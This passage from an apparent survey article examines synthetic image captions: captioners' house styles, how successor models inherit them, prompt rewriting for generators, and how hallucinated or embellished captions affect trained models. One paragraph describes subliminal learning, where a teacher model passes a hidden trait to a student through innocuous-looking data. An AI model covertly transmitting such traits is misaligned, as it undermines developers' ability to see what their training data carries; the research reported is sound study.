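The classifier works without layout or word order, and it loses little accuracy when another model changes the wording. Tao and colleagues conclude that the style lies largely in selection and perspective. That is probably right, but the tests don't completely separate selection from wording. The paraphrasers were small models that may have kept many of the original words, and a list of keywords still shows whether a captioner tends to use "digit" or "number". Shuffling the words also preserves a caption's length, which differs a great deal between captioners.

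Direct counts support the point about selection. Gemini used an average of 5.2 basic colour words per caption, Claude 3.0 and GPT-4o 2.1. Subtler colour terms appeared in 55 per cent of Gemini's captions and 23 per cent of GPT-4o's. When a language model ranked each image's three captions by detail, it put Gemini's first 84 per cent of the time and GPT-4o's last 72 per cent of the time.

The captions also differ in structure. Tao and colleagues had three language models describe them, and according to all three descriptions, Gemini nearly always opens with the camera's viewpoint. The descriptions conflict on whether Claude or GPT-4o wrote the shorter captions, so they warrant some caution.

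A house style belongs to a particular model, and the same company's next model may have a different one. *VibeCheck* (2024) compared captions of 1,000 MS-COCO images and found that GPT-4V wrote poetically and told a story about each scene, while Gemini 1.5 Flash was more literal. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, is the plainest of the three models in Tao and colleagues' comparison.

*Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints* (McGovern, Stureborg et al., 2024) compared how often ordinary language models use each part of speech. Models from one family often had similar profiles, and tuning a model for chat changed its profile without changing its architecture. The paper takes this as a sign that the training data may produce the fingerprint directly. If so, a captioner could pass its writing habits to a model trained on its captions.

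### From captions to pictures

Tao and colleagues also tested whether the style shows up in images. They gave captions by Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to existing text-to-image models as prompts, then trained an image classifier to identify the captioner from the resulting picture. The best accuracy was 49.85 per cent, on pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. The same type of classifier reached 76.7 per cent when it sorted natural photographs by source dataset. Volunteers who saw only the generated pictures and the original photograph identified the captioner 41.6 per cent of the time.

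The accuracy of 49.85 per cent is a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, so the paper understates it by calling it barely above guessing. The figure for natural photographs is about two thirds of the way. Some of the captioner's influence reaches the picture. When the team prompted FLUX with keywords alone, accuracy was 43.2 per cent, so most of that influence survives without the captioner's prose.

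The captioner's style seems to disappear inside the image generator. A simple classifier could still identify the captioner from the text encoder's output, with 99.7 per cent accuracy for T5 and 94.1 per cent for CLIP. But the generators then failed to reproduce much of what the captions specified. One caption describing a high-angle view produced a picture at eye level. Gemini's captions were by far the most detailed, yet GPT-5 rated the pictures made from GPT-4o's captions as slightly more detailed.

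Tao and colleagues' experiment shows that a captioner's style transfers weakly through prompting, but it leaves open how much that style affects text-to-image models trained on the captions. The experiment changed only the prompts. All the pictures came from generators that were already trained, and each generator gives the same look to every captioner's pictures. Recaptioning changes the generator itself, because the generator trains on the new captions.

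A direct test would be to train copies of one generator on the same pictures, each with a different captioner's text, then give every copy the same plain prompts and check whether a classifier can tell their pictures apart. Zeng and colleagues trained generators this way on captions from five Qwen models, but they measured benchmark scores and did not try to identify the captioner from the pictures. They also found that higher-scoring caption sets tended to be longer, so the effects of style and length are hard to separate.

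A captioner's style may have only a modest effect on how generated pictures look, because the training pictures are the same whichever model describes them. Captions that mention mood, for example, would not obviously make a generator's pictures moodier. The style is more likely to affect how the generator responds to words. If a captioner mentions "high contrast" only for certain kinds of picture, a generator trained on its captions will learn that usage.

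### Evidence from trained successors

The clearest direct evidence of inherited style in models that write text comes from *I can't believe there's no images!* (Gu, Clark and Kembhavi, 2022), which trained captioners without pictures. CLIP's text encoder turned each training caption into a list of numbers, and a language model learned to turn those numbers, with some random noise added, back into the caption. At test time, the language model received numbers in the same format from CLIP's image encoder and used them to describe pictures.

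One captioner trained on human-written captions from MS-COCO, and another trained on 100,000 captions by GPT-3 Curie, an OpenAI language model that could not process images. Curie wrote each caption from two keywords, with 20 MS-COCO captions as examples. Both captioners described the same MS-COCO pictures. The one trained on Curie's text used "pictured" and "lays" about 100 times as often as the other, "cityscape" 54 times as often and "sunny" 3.5 times as often. For a picture of a cat on a keyboard, it wrote "a cat lays on a computer keyboard", while the captioner trained on human-written text wrote "a cat is laying on a laptop computer".

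Both sentences describe the picture reasonably well, but the first scored 0.43 and the second 1.94 on CIDEr, a standard measure of overlap with human captions. Over the whole test set, the captioner trained on Curie's text scored 69.0 and the one trained on human captions scored 98.4. Gu and colleagues attribute many of the errors of captioners trained on model-written text to style, so the gap overstates how much worse the descriptions were.

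The experiment is convincing because the two captioners had the same design and described the same pictures, so the training text is the likely source of the difference. The habits passed on even though the team had tried to prevent it by choosing keywords to match the word frequencies of MS-COCO. This stopped words from becoming too rare but not from becoming too common. GPT-J, an open language model, caused less of the problem, and the captioner trained on its best set of captions scored 78.9.

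This evidence has limits, too. The paper lists only a handful of striking words, and a word that people almost never use in captions can easily show a hundredfold ratio. The paper doesn't report how often Curie wrote "pictured", so the successor may have used the word as often as Curie did, less often or more often. Curie was also not a captioner. A picture would limit what a real captioner could write, though it would still leave plenty of room for "pictured".

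There seems to be no published count of how often newer vision-language models repeat the characteristic phrases of the captioners whose captions they trained on. The ten-word phrase that Share-Captioner shared with GPT-4V suggests that models can inherit such phrases, but it comes from captions of a single picture. GPT-4V's captions also helped train ShareGPT4V-7B, one of the four captioners used for MONET, a dataset from 2026. GPT-4V's habits could therefore have passed into MONET, but nobody appears to have checked whether they did.

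Huang, Tong and Chen (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models*. They trained each of four small vision-language models on the output of each of four larger ones, separately for four datasets, which gave 64 student models. One dataset, Localized Narratives, consists of image descriptions. The others cover geometry problems, arithmetic with tables, and web-page screenshots.

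Huang and colleagues' test assumes that a teacher will give unusually high probabilities to the words of its own student. The teacher's confidence in a token of the student's answer is defined as log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the teacher gives that token. They average this over the answer, then subtract the teacher's average confidence in answers to the same question from unrelated models. The subtraction removes the effect of easy questions, whose answers every model can predict. This step appears to be essential, since *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that neither a teacher's raw probabilities nor a plain comparison of outputs could reliably identify the students of text-only models.

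With the subtraction, a true teacher and student scored higher than an unrelated pair about 85 per cent of the time, while seven older fingerprinting methods did no better than chance. The students therefore inherited something specific to their teachers. The score can't show whether this was phrasing, selection or shared mistakes, and the result combines image descriptions with geometry and web pages.

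Experiments on text-only models show more directly that a model picks up the style of the model whose responses it is tuned on. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers tuned two different models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The researchers also tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one on responses from Llama and the other on responses from Gemma, and a classifier told them apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

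Sentence patterns also pass from teacher to student. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students preferentially reproduce their own teacher's part-of-speech sequences, even after formatting markers are removed. Later training may not erase such traces. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that the fingerprint of a model's original training data was still detectable in its output after fine-tuning.

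Stock phrases may be the easiest part of a style to remove. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) found "Let's solve this step by step" in 66 of 200 Claude 3.5 Sonnet responses, but also cites evidence that a customised prompt can suppress such habits when a teacher model writes training data. A developer could likewise tell a captioner never to write "the image depicts", but Tao and colleagues' paraphrasing results suggest that much of the house style would remain.

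These findings probably carry over to vision-language models, which learn captions by the same next-token prediction. It is less certain how strongly they apply, because captions are only part of these models' training data and later training on conversations may mask the captioner's style. The style should be strongest in a model last trained on one captioner's text, as Share-Captioner was.

A captioner may also pass on traits that are not visible in its captions. In research on subliminal learning, a teacher model with a preference for owls writes sequences of numbers, and a student tuned on those numbers names the owl as its favourite animal more often than before. This works only if the student and teacher share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) examines whether such traits also carry over into image generation. The language model inside Qwen3-VL-8B is also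 the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image 2.1, so the researchers can replace the encoder with a student. The students' training data contain no images, so the study does not test captioning, but it gives developers a reason to be careful when a captioner and its successor share a base model. Deleting telltale phrases from the captions would not remove a trait passed on this way.

### Rewriting prompts in the style of captions

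People rarely type prompts that look like synthetic captions, so many image and video systems use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the generator. *Waver* (2025), which presents a video generator, says the purpose is to bring user input as close as possible to the training captions. It uses GPT-4.1 as the rewriter and gives it several training captions as examples.

The required style can be very different from ordinary writing. The video model in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) trained on long captions in JSON, a data format with labelled fields. Its rewriter first uses a language model to expand the prompt into a plain description of under 1,000 characters, then converts that description to the JSON format. The developers found this more reliable than doing both steps at once.

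In the i1 experiment, Zeng and colleagues trained generators on all short captions, all long captions, and mixes of the two. In the full results, a generator's dependence on caption style grows with the share of long captions. The scores are for GenEval's short prompts, and the language model Qwen3-4B did the rewriting.

| Long captions in training | Prompts unchanged | Repeated 4 times | Repeated 20 times | Rewritten |
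|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

As the share of long captions rises, the models get better at rewritten prompts and worse at unchanged ones, the kind people might type. The gain stops at 60 per cent long captions, but the loss continues. A model trained only on long captions is therefore no better on rewritten prompts than one trained on 60 per cent, and it is much worse on unchanged ones.

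Prompt length accounts for a good part of this. Repeating a prompt adds no information, yet four repeats nearly tripled the score of the model trained only on long captions. The further gain from rewriting could come from added detail, more natural text or wording closer to the training captions. The rewriter and the captioner are both from the Qwen3 family, so they may well share some phrasing.

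However, matching the training style can't be the whole explanation. Rewriting also helped the model trained only on short captions, even though it made the prompts less like that model's training text. Part of the benefit may come from describing the scene more explicitly.

In *CAPE-T2V*, Jia, Hua and Zhang (2026) tried to isolate the differences in style that remain when captions share the same structure. They fine-tuned two existing video generators, Wan2.2 and LTX-2.3, on 54,000 videos. A large Qwen model first wrote a detailed description of each video. From these descriptions, the same model wrote one set of training captions, and a smaller model, which would later rewrite users' prompts, wrote another. Captions in both sets had the same six parts, including the main object, the background and the camera, but the sets could still differ in phrasing, choice of detail and the order of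 information within each part.

Using the same model to write the training captions and rewrite the prompts helped a little. For texts of equal length, it brought the captions about 11 per cent closer to the rewritten prompts on a statistical measure of distance. Scores rose on all three benchmarks for both generators, by between 0.3 and 1.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for Wan2.2 on StoryEval, which measures how many of the events in a prompt happen in the video.

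| Setup | Events completed |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 45.9% |
| Prompts rewritten, generator unchanged | 64.6% |
| Generator also trained on captions with the same structure | 67.6% |
| Generator trained on captions by the prompt rewriter itself | 69.2% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting the prompts, and the finer details of style added 1.6 points. Jia and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance could account for some of that gain. All six comparisons favour the matched style, but they come from just two pairs of trained generators, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results.

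The smaller model in this system learned to write from about 735,000 examples whose target captions came from the large Qwen model. One captioner's style therefore shaped the rewriter, then the generator's new training captions, and then every prompt the generator receives. If a user asks only for a dog on a beach, the rewriter has to fill in the light, the camera angle and the background, and it will tend to choose what its training captions usually mention.

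Such a style is also hard to replace. Jia and colleagues note that to use a new rewriter, they would have to regenerate the training captions and retrain the generator. A developer who dislikes the captioner's style may find it easier to keep it.

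## Exaggerated and invented detail, and whether successors learn it

A house style can be harmless, but captions also contain claims that their pictures don't support, and successors train on those too.

### Embellishment, hallucination and omission

Suppose a photograph shows a pen on a desk beside four white envelopes, each printed with a hospital's name. A captioner writes, "Three white envelopes, likely for mailing purposes, lie beside a pen, creating a serene atmosphere."

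"Three" is a hallucination because it contradicts the picture. Naming something absent, such as a stamp, would also be a hallucination. Leaving out the hospital's name is an omission. The remarks about mailing and serenity are embellishments, meaning content that goes beyond what the image supports, such as mood, praise, purpose or unwarranted precision.

Embellishments are hard to judge. The remark that the envelopes are "likely" for mailing is probably true, since most envelopes are, but it comes from general knowledge and would fit almost any picture of envelopes. If these had stamps and addresses, the picture would support it. The word "likely" also makes the remark almost impossible to disprove. Descriptions of mood are hard to judge because mood is a matter of degree. Most people might call a misty lake serene, but fewer would say that of office stationery.

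Researchers often score captions by precision, the share of a caption's claims that are true of the image, and recall, the share of the image's relevant content that the caption states. Hallucinations lower precision and omissions lower recall, but the effect of embellishments depends on how the checker treats them. The example makes five claims, about number, colour, position, purpose and mood. Its precision is 80 per cent if the checker counts both embellishments as true, 67 per cent if it excludes them and 40 per cent if it counts them as false.

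Similar faults appear in Recap-DataComp-1B, the set of 1.3 billion captions by Li and colleagues. One caption describes a beach scene as lively but omits the beach's name, Siesta Key, which was in the original text. Another describes a buckle as a charm and gives its lettering as "The Tike Brotherhood", although the original text has "trike", not "tike".

### Why captioners add unsupported detail

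The language model inside a captioner can often predict the next word of a caption from the earlier words alone. After "envelopes, likely for", the word "mailing" is a good guess whatever the photograph shows. *ReflectCAP* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely held view that the model relies more on such predictions as a caption gets longer, until it describes what is probable rather than what is in the image.

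Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this in the captioner's probabilities. For each token c_k in a caption of image I, they computed P(c_k | I, c_<k), its probability given the image and the earlier tokens, and P(c_k | c_<k), its probability given the earlier tokens alone. In 1,000 captions whose hallucinated words GPT-4o had marked, tokens that were easy to predict without the image were more likely to be hallucinated, but the scores of true and false words overlapped heavily. The overlap makes sense, because "blue" is easy to predict after "clear" whether or not the sky is blue.

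The language model's earlier training on text also affects hallucination. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) compares vision-language models built on differently trained language models and finds that one kind of text training leads to fewer hallucinations in detailed captions.

Instructions can add to the problem. Li and colleagues told their captioner to be as descriptive as possible. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports repetitive phrasing in about 3 per cent of its synthetic captions for Facebook and Instagram videos. A small language model, Llama 3B, was then told to rewrite the captions "vividly" in under thirty words. This removed the repetition, but when a language model receives only the caption, any vividness it adds comes from patterns in its training, not from the video.

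Min and colleagues more directly tested the effect of demanding detail. Eight vision-language models described 400 pictures, once after a plain request for detail and once with three detailed human captions as examples. Precision was the share of statements that a checker could verify, and recall was the share of questions about the picture that could be answered from the caption alone. With the examples, precision fell for all eight models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's precision dropped from 68.3 to 49.9 per cent, and its recall also fell slightly. GPT-4.1-mini lost 1.7 points of precision and gained 3.4 points of recall. The examples contained more detail than the weaker models could make out in a picture, so these models seem to have guessed the rest.

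Length by itself is a weaker explanation. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) cites evidence that asking for more detail can increase hallucination, but *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reports a method for producing longer captions that stay "largely accurate". Captioners trained on short captions learn to stop early, and the method makes the token that ends a caption less probable. A captioner can probably write more without inventing anything as long as there are visible things left to describe.

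Yu and colleagues also found little connection between a caption's length and its share of errors. GPT-4o classified 17.0 per cent of the objects mentioned in LLaVA-1.6's captions, which averaged 118 words, as absent from the picture. The figure was 19.7 per cent for Share-Captioner's captions, which averaged 154 words, and 18.8 per cent for the original web text of the same images, which averaged 10 words. The longer captions still contained more errors in total, because they mentioned about three times as many objects.

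### How often captions are wrong

People wrote the original text, and they seldom invent objects in their own photographs. They do mention things outside the frame, and GPT-4o may also miss things that are there. The paper by Yu and colleagues is an unfinished draft, with placeholders for some details, so its exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, GPT-4o found nearly the same error rate in the human and synthetic text, which means the rate includes more than invented detail. Other measurements of this kind could have the same problem.

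The most useful comparison of caption datasets is in *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent's Hunyuan team. The team took 1,000 captions from each dataset and used GPT-4o to split them into visual details and judge each detail. The team also ran its own captioner on the images from two earlier datasets.

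| Captions | Details per caption | Wrong details | Captions with no wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapsFusion-120M | 2.58 | 14% | 72.3% |
| Hunyuan captioner, same images | 6.90 | 5.4% | 73.9% |
| Recap-DataComp-1B | 6.95 | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| Hunyuan captioner, same images | 6.64 | 5.6% | 73.3% |
| Hunyuan-Recap100M, the team's own dataset | 8.10 | 4.2% | 77.9% |

The share of error-free captions can be misleading. CapsFusion's details are wrong more than twice as often as the Hunyuan captioner's, but its captions contain so few details that most have no errors, and its share of error-free captions is nearly as high.

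Errors in Recap-DataComp-1B cluster in some captions. If each detail had an independent 24.9 per cent chance of being wrong, a caption with 6.95 details would have no errors with probability 0.751^6.95, or about 14 per cent. The actual share of error-free captions was 29.7 per cent, about twice as high. Captions average about 1.7 wrong details overall, so those with errors must average about 2.5. Some of this clustering may arise because captions vary in length and short ones are more often error-free. Some pictures are also harder than others, and one mistake can lead to more, as when a captioner mistakes a buckle for a charm and then describes the charm.

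When errors cluster in the same captions, a developer who discards flawed captions has more clean ones left. But if the errors also gather around particular kinds of picture, the successor model gets few correct examples of those pictures.

GPT-4o is an imperfect judge here too, and its judgements may favour Tencent's captioner because it wrote that captioner's first training captions. This bias probably can't explain a gap as large as that between 24.9 and 5.6 per cent on the same images.

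Newer captioners still make many mistakes. In Min and colleagues' test, the checker could not confirm 24 per cent of the statements by the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and 21 per cent of those by the 32-billion-parameter version. Other models from this family wrote the captions for GPIC and i1.

In *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini-3-Pro described 1,000 pictures in about 200 words each, and paid annotators corrected every factual mistake. They found at least one mistake in 26 per cent of captions for nature photographs, 41 per cent for charts, 68 per cent for screenshots, 88 per cent for film frames and 90 per cent for posters. The team had chosen pictures likely to cause errors, so these rates are higher than an ordinary collection would give. Captions of film frames and posters mostly got spatial relations wrong, captions of charts and screenshots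 misread text, and captions of nature photographs confused colours and categories.

None of these studies measures embellishment. Zhang and colleagues counted visual details, and Wang and colleagues told Gemini to avoid subjective matters such as emotional atmosphere. A caption can therefore score well even if it ends with a sentence about serenity.

### Training a captioner to make fewer errors

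To build their captioner, Zhang and colleagues first had GPT-4o describe each image. They told it to avoid subjective comments, such as "gives a sense of tranquility", and to use specific names, such as "Eiffel Tower" instead of "a metal tower". GPT-4o then received the image's title and could add names from it if the picture supported them. The results still contained many hallucinations. People reviewed them and kept 43,408 captions, and the team tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on these.

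The next stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The tuned model wrote eight captions for each of 300,000 images, sampling at temperature 1. A critic made of two 72-billion-parameter models split each caption into details and checked them against the image. The best and worst captions for an image formed a pair.

For an image x with preferred caption y_w and rejected caption y_l, DPO minimises

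−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the preferred caption becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the frozen copy.

Long captions have more room for error, so the model could have learned simply to write less. The team prevented this by choosing pairs so that preferred and rejected captions had about the same average length, which left 218,000 pairs. When progress stalled, they replaced the frozen copy with the improved model, used it to write new captions, and trained on another 139,000 pairs. On held-out images, the share of clean captions rose from 48.3 per cent for the original Qwen2-VL-7B to 77.9 per cent, with the extra round contributing 3.4 points of the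 gain.

This is a form of self-training in which captions are checked against the picture. The critic scores visual details, so it probably does little to remove praise or comments on mood. Removing those depends mainly on the instruction to GPT-4o and the human review, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how many subjective remarks remain in the finished dataset.

They then trained vision-language models on 20 million captions from each of several sources and averaged the scores on 15 tests. The average was 53.1 with alt-text, 58.3 with captions by the original Qwen2-VL-7B and 59.4 with captions by the Hunyuan captioner. Most of the gain over alt-text therefore came from recaptioning with a reasonably good model, and the extra work on errors added about one point. One of the 15 tests measures the share of the trained model's own captions that are clean. Without that test, the Hunyuan captions'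 advantage over the original Qwen2-VL-7B captions shrinks to about half a point.

The Hunyuan captions had a larger lead, 43.8 to 40.0, on a separate test of recognising things in 20 categories, from plants to landmarks. The Hunyuan captioner also used names from the original text, so the lead may come from those names rather than from fewer errors.

It is also hard to tell what caused the gains in image generation. The team reports that FID, a measure of the distance between generated and real images, fell from 28.8 to 15.5 on MS-COCO pictures after it tuned an image generator on its captions. But FID had already fallen to 21.1 when the untuned generator received the team's captions as prompts instead of the original ones, so more than half of the improvement came from the prompts. The team also did not compare its generator with one tuned on less accurate captions.

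### How well models find the errors

Checking captions by hand is expensive. Wang and colleagues paid 12 yuan to have a correct caption checked and 17 yuan for one with errors. At the lower price, checking 100 million captions would cost 1.2 billion yuan. Developers therefore use models as checkers, and DetailVerifyBench tests how well those models find errors.

A model receives a picture and a caption, and must copy out the caption and mark exactly the words that are wrong. On real errors made by Gemini-3-Pro, the largest Qwen3.5 model did best. About 15 per cent of the words it marked were wrong, and it found about 16 per cent of the wrong words. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures and has a maximum of 1, was 0.13. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.12, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 0.07.

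The benchmark also has a set of planted errors. Gemini-3-Flash altered facts in the corrected captions, and GPT-5.2 then tried to spot the changes without seeing the picture. The team dropped any change that GPT-5.2 caught and had Gemini-3-Flash try again, so that only errors that required the picture to detect remained. Even so, models found the planted errors far more easily than the original ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.66 on the planted errors and GPT-5.4 0.45.

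A likely reason is that captioners and checkers make similar guesses. In a caption for one Mac screenshot, Gemini-3-Pro listed the Safari browser icon in the dock, where it usually sits, but the icon wasn't there. Most of the checkers missed the mistake. A planted error doesn't come from the captioner's guesses, so the captioner and the checker are less likely to share it.

GPT-4o judged one detail at a time for Zhang and colleagues, which is easier than marking the exact words, so the low scores don't invalidate their rates. But the scores do suggest that a filter may perform well on planted errors and still miss most real ones. Planted errors are still useful for choosing a checker, because the models ranked in nearly the same order on planted errors as on real ones (a correlation of 0.86 for F1). Models released since then may do better.

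### False associations in image and video generators

Flawed captions could teach a successor two different things. It could learn a false association between a word and some visual content, for instance if a captioner keeps calling coyotes wolves. It could also learn a general habit of exaggerating, by adding mood and praise or asserting things it can't make out, which would show up in its captions of new pictures. False associations are the main concern for a text-to-image model, because it writes no captions.

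Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024) ran an early controlled test in *Precision or Recall?*. They used about 8,000 images with human-written descriptions of both the whole scene and many separate regions. They varied recall by adding up to three region descriptions to each caption, and precision by having a language model introduce a few errors into a share of the sentences while leaving most of each altered sentence true. They tuned copies of the text-to-image model PixArt-α on 20 combinations of the two and scored how well the pictures matched prompts about colour, shape, texture and position.

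| Sentences left unaltered | No region descriptions | Three region descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than recall. Short captions without errors beat long captions with errors in every sentence, but long captions with errors in half their sentences scored slightly higher than the error-free short ones. A developer who makes captions more accurate by cutting detail could end up with a worse generator.

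They also tuned two versions of Stable Diffusion on captions that three models wrote for 118,000 MS-COCO images. BLIP-2's captions mentioned an average of 2.1 things, and 93 per cent of their statements were correct. LLaVA's mentioned 4.9, with 91 per cent correct, and those of a small model called uform mentioned 6.5, with 83 per cent correct. The generators tuned on BLIP-2's captions did better than those tuned on uform's, by 0.006 and 0.010, and the generators tuned on LLaVA's did better than both. The gaps are small, and they also used LLaVA to check whether the statements were correct.

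Yu and colleagues' study shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of errors in ordinary datasets. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 400,000 images with captions from Share-Captioner, captions from LLaVA or the original text, and tested each version on prompts about position, colour, number and features such as open eyes. The version tuned on Share-Captioner's text followed 41.5 per cent of the prompts, LLaVA's 38.8 per cent and the original text's 36.5 per cent. Share-Captioner had the highest rate of hallucinated objects of the three, so its fuller descriptions must have outweighed any harm from the errors.

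To reduce that harm, they made the generator give less weight to words that the captioner could easily predict without the image. This raised the average by 1.5 points for both captioners, but FID got worse with LLaVA's captions, accuracy on number fell from 21 to 12 per cent, and most other settings of the threshold gave lower averages. The method needs little extra computation because it uses probabilities that developers normally throw away, but the result looks fragile.

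The cleanest evidence comes from *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The team generated simple videos of one to three letters drifting across a black background, so they knew every letter's colour, size, font, direction and speed exactly and could write captions with any chosen precision and recall. A precision of 0.7 meant that each stated attribute had a 30 per cent chance of being replaced by a random wrong value, and a recall of 0.7 meant that each true attribute had a 30 per cent chance of being left out. The team trained 35 text-to-video models from scratch on the same 50,000 videos, one for each combination of seven levels of precision and five of recall.

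The test gave the trained models correct captions as prompts and compared the letters in the generated videos with those in the true videos, pixel by pixel. The score is in decibels, and higher is better.

| Training captions | Match with the true letters |
|---|---|
| Perfect | 12.3 dB |
| 99% precision, full recall | 12.4 dB |
| 95% precision, full recall | 6.6 dB |
| 30% precision, full recall | 4.3 dB |
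| Full precision, 30% recall | 4.8 dB |

Most of the damage from false statements occurred as precision fell from 99 to 95 per cent. That drop puts errors in many more captions, because each letter has seven independent attributes and a caption for two letters therefore makes at least 14 claims. About 87 per cent of such captions are entirely correct at 99 per cent precision, compared with about half at 95 per cent.

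The drop may be less sharp for real pictures. The score depends on exact positions, so a letter in the wrong place counts as almost completely wrong, however well the model draws it. In Recap-DataComp-1B about a quarter of the details are wrong, yet generators trained on it improved when they received prompts in the same style.

False statements in captions also weakened control over individual attributes. With perfect captions, the letters had the requested colour 95 per cent of the time. This fell to 21 per cent at 50 per cent precision and to 8 per cent at 30 per cent precision, close to the 10 per cent expected from choosing at random among ten colours. At 50 per cent precision, half the letters described as red really are red, so a model that had learned the captions perfectly would draw a red letter half the time when asked for one. Errors in captions can therefore do more harm than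 their frequency suggests, at least for a model of this size with this much data.

Omission did less harm to colour accuracy, which was 39 per cent when captions left out half the attributes but got the rest right. But models trained on captions with 30 per cent recall needed at least twice as much computation as a model trained on perfect captions to reach the same level of error. When captions never mentioned colour, each training run came to favour different colours instead of reproducing the even mix in the videos.

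Zheng and colleagues also tried to repair the damage afterwards. One method was classifier-free guidance, a standard technique that strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt, p, and one without it, u. It then uses u + w(p − u), where a larger w gives the prompt more weight. For a model trained at 70 per cent precision and recall, guidance raised accuracy on size from 66 to 80 per cent, but the match with the true letters rose only from 5.0 to 6.3 dB.

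The other method was further training on up to 10,000 videos with perfect captions. For single letters, 5,000 such videos recovered about 55 per cent of the lost quality at 90 per cent precision and 43 per cent at 70 per cent. At 50 per cent precision or below, further training barely helped. Zheng and colleagues conclude that omissions are easier to repair, because a model trained on them has nothing false to unlearn. Their results support this only for mild omission. Recovery was complete at 90 per cent recall but under 20 per cent at 70 per cent recall or below.

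The planted errors in this experiment are random, which limits how far its results apply to captioners, whose errors are often systematic. If a caption gives the wrong colour at random 30 per cent of the time, "red" still appears with red letters far more often than with any other colour, so more data and stronger guidance can recover the right meaning. But if a captioner calls every coyote a wolf, its captions are consistent, and a generator trained on them will learn the wrong meaning however much data it gets. The experiment does not compare random and systematic errors at the same precision.

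### Whether captioners learn to exaggerate

A vision-language model can learn to overstate even from true captions. Suppose human captions always give the number of windows on a house, and the most common number is four, which 40 per cent of the houses have. A model that can't make out the windows still has to predict a number during training, and its best guess is four. Because the captions always include the number, training never rewards leaving it out. With greedy decoding, the trained model will write "four windows" for every house whose windows it can't make out, and it will be wrong 60 per cent of the time.

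Min and colleagues found an effect of this kind. They tuned two vision-language models on 9,647 detailed captions written by people, then tuned fresh copies on captions that their own method, ReflectCAP, produced for the same images. ReflectCAP uses 30 example images to identify what a model tends to invent and what it tends to miss, and records both in short notes. The model writes one caption using the notes on what to avoid and another using the notes on what to include, then merges the two captions.

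| Model and training captions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B, no extra training | 64.1% | 54.9% |
| Tuned on human captions | 58.2% | 56.5% |
| Tuned on ReflectCAP captions | 66.5% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 68.3% | 57.9% |
| Tuned on human captions | 57.1% | 58.0% |
| Tuned on ReflectCAP captions | 69.9% | 63.5% |

The human captions were presumably more accurate than the models' own, yet training on them lowered precision by 6 and 11 points and hardly improved recall. The models seem to have learned how much detail a caption should contain without learning to recognize that detail in the image. The synthetic captions were closer to what the models could recognize.

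Smaller captioners are commonly trained on captions from larger ones. *Bridging the Visual Gap* (2024) cites a finding that a smaller, weaker model hallucinated significantly more after training on GPT-4V's output. It proposes identifying what the smaller model can't perceive and simplifying those parts of the captions before training. On this account, a successor can hallucinate more than its teacher even if it inherits none of the teacher's mistakes.

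A model that trains on its own captions should avoid this problem, because they contain no detail beyond its abilities. *Patch Matters* (2025) provides some evidence for this. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was tuned on its own detailed captions, its accuracy on difficult yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture rose slightly, from 82.7 to 83.8 per cent. With improved versions of the captions, it reached 84.4 per cent. These questions test recognition, though, so a model could answer them well and still invent things when it writes freely.

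Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether a captioner's error rate passes to its successors. They had each vision-language model they trained caption 1,000 images before and after the same light tuning on other tasks, and counted the captions without hallucinations.

| Training captions | Clean captions by the trained model | After light tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-text | 68.4% | 39.3% |
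| Recap-DataComp-1B | 33.8% | 43.6% |
| Original Qwen2-VL-7B | 65.1% | 66.2% |
| Hunyuan captioner | 73.9% | 71.9% |

Before tuning, the successors' rates were close to those of their training captions, which were 29.7 per cent for Recap-DataComp-1B and 77.9 per cent for Hunyuan-Recap100M. A large gap remained after tuning. Caption length can't explain the gap, because the Hunyuan captions are about twice as long as the others and so have more room for error.

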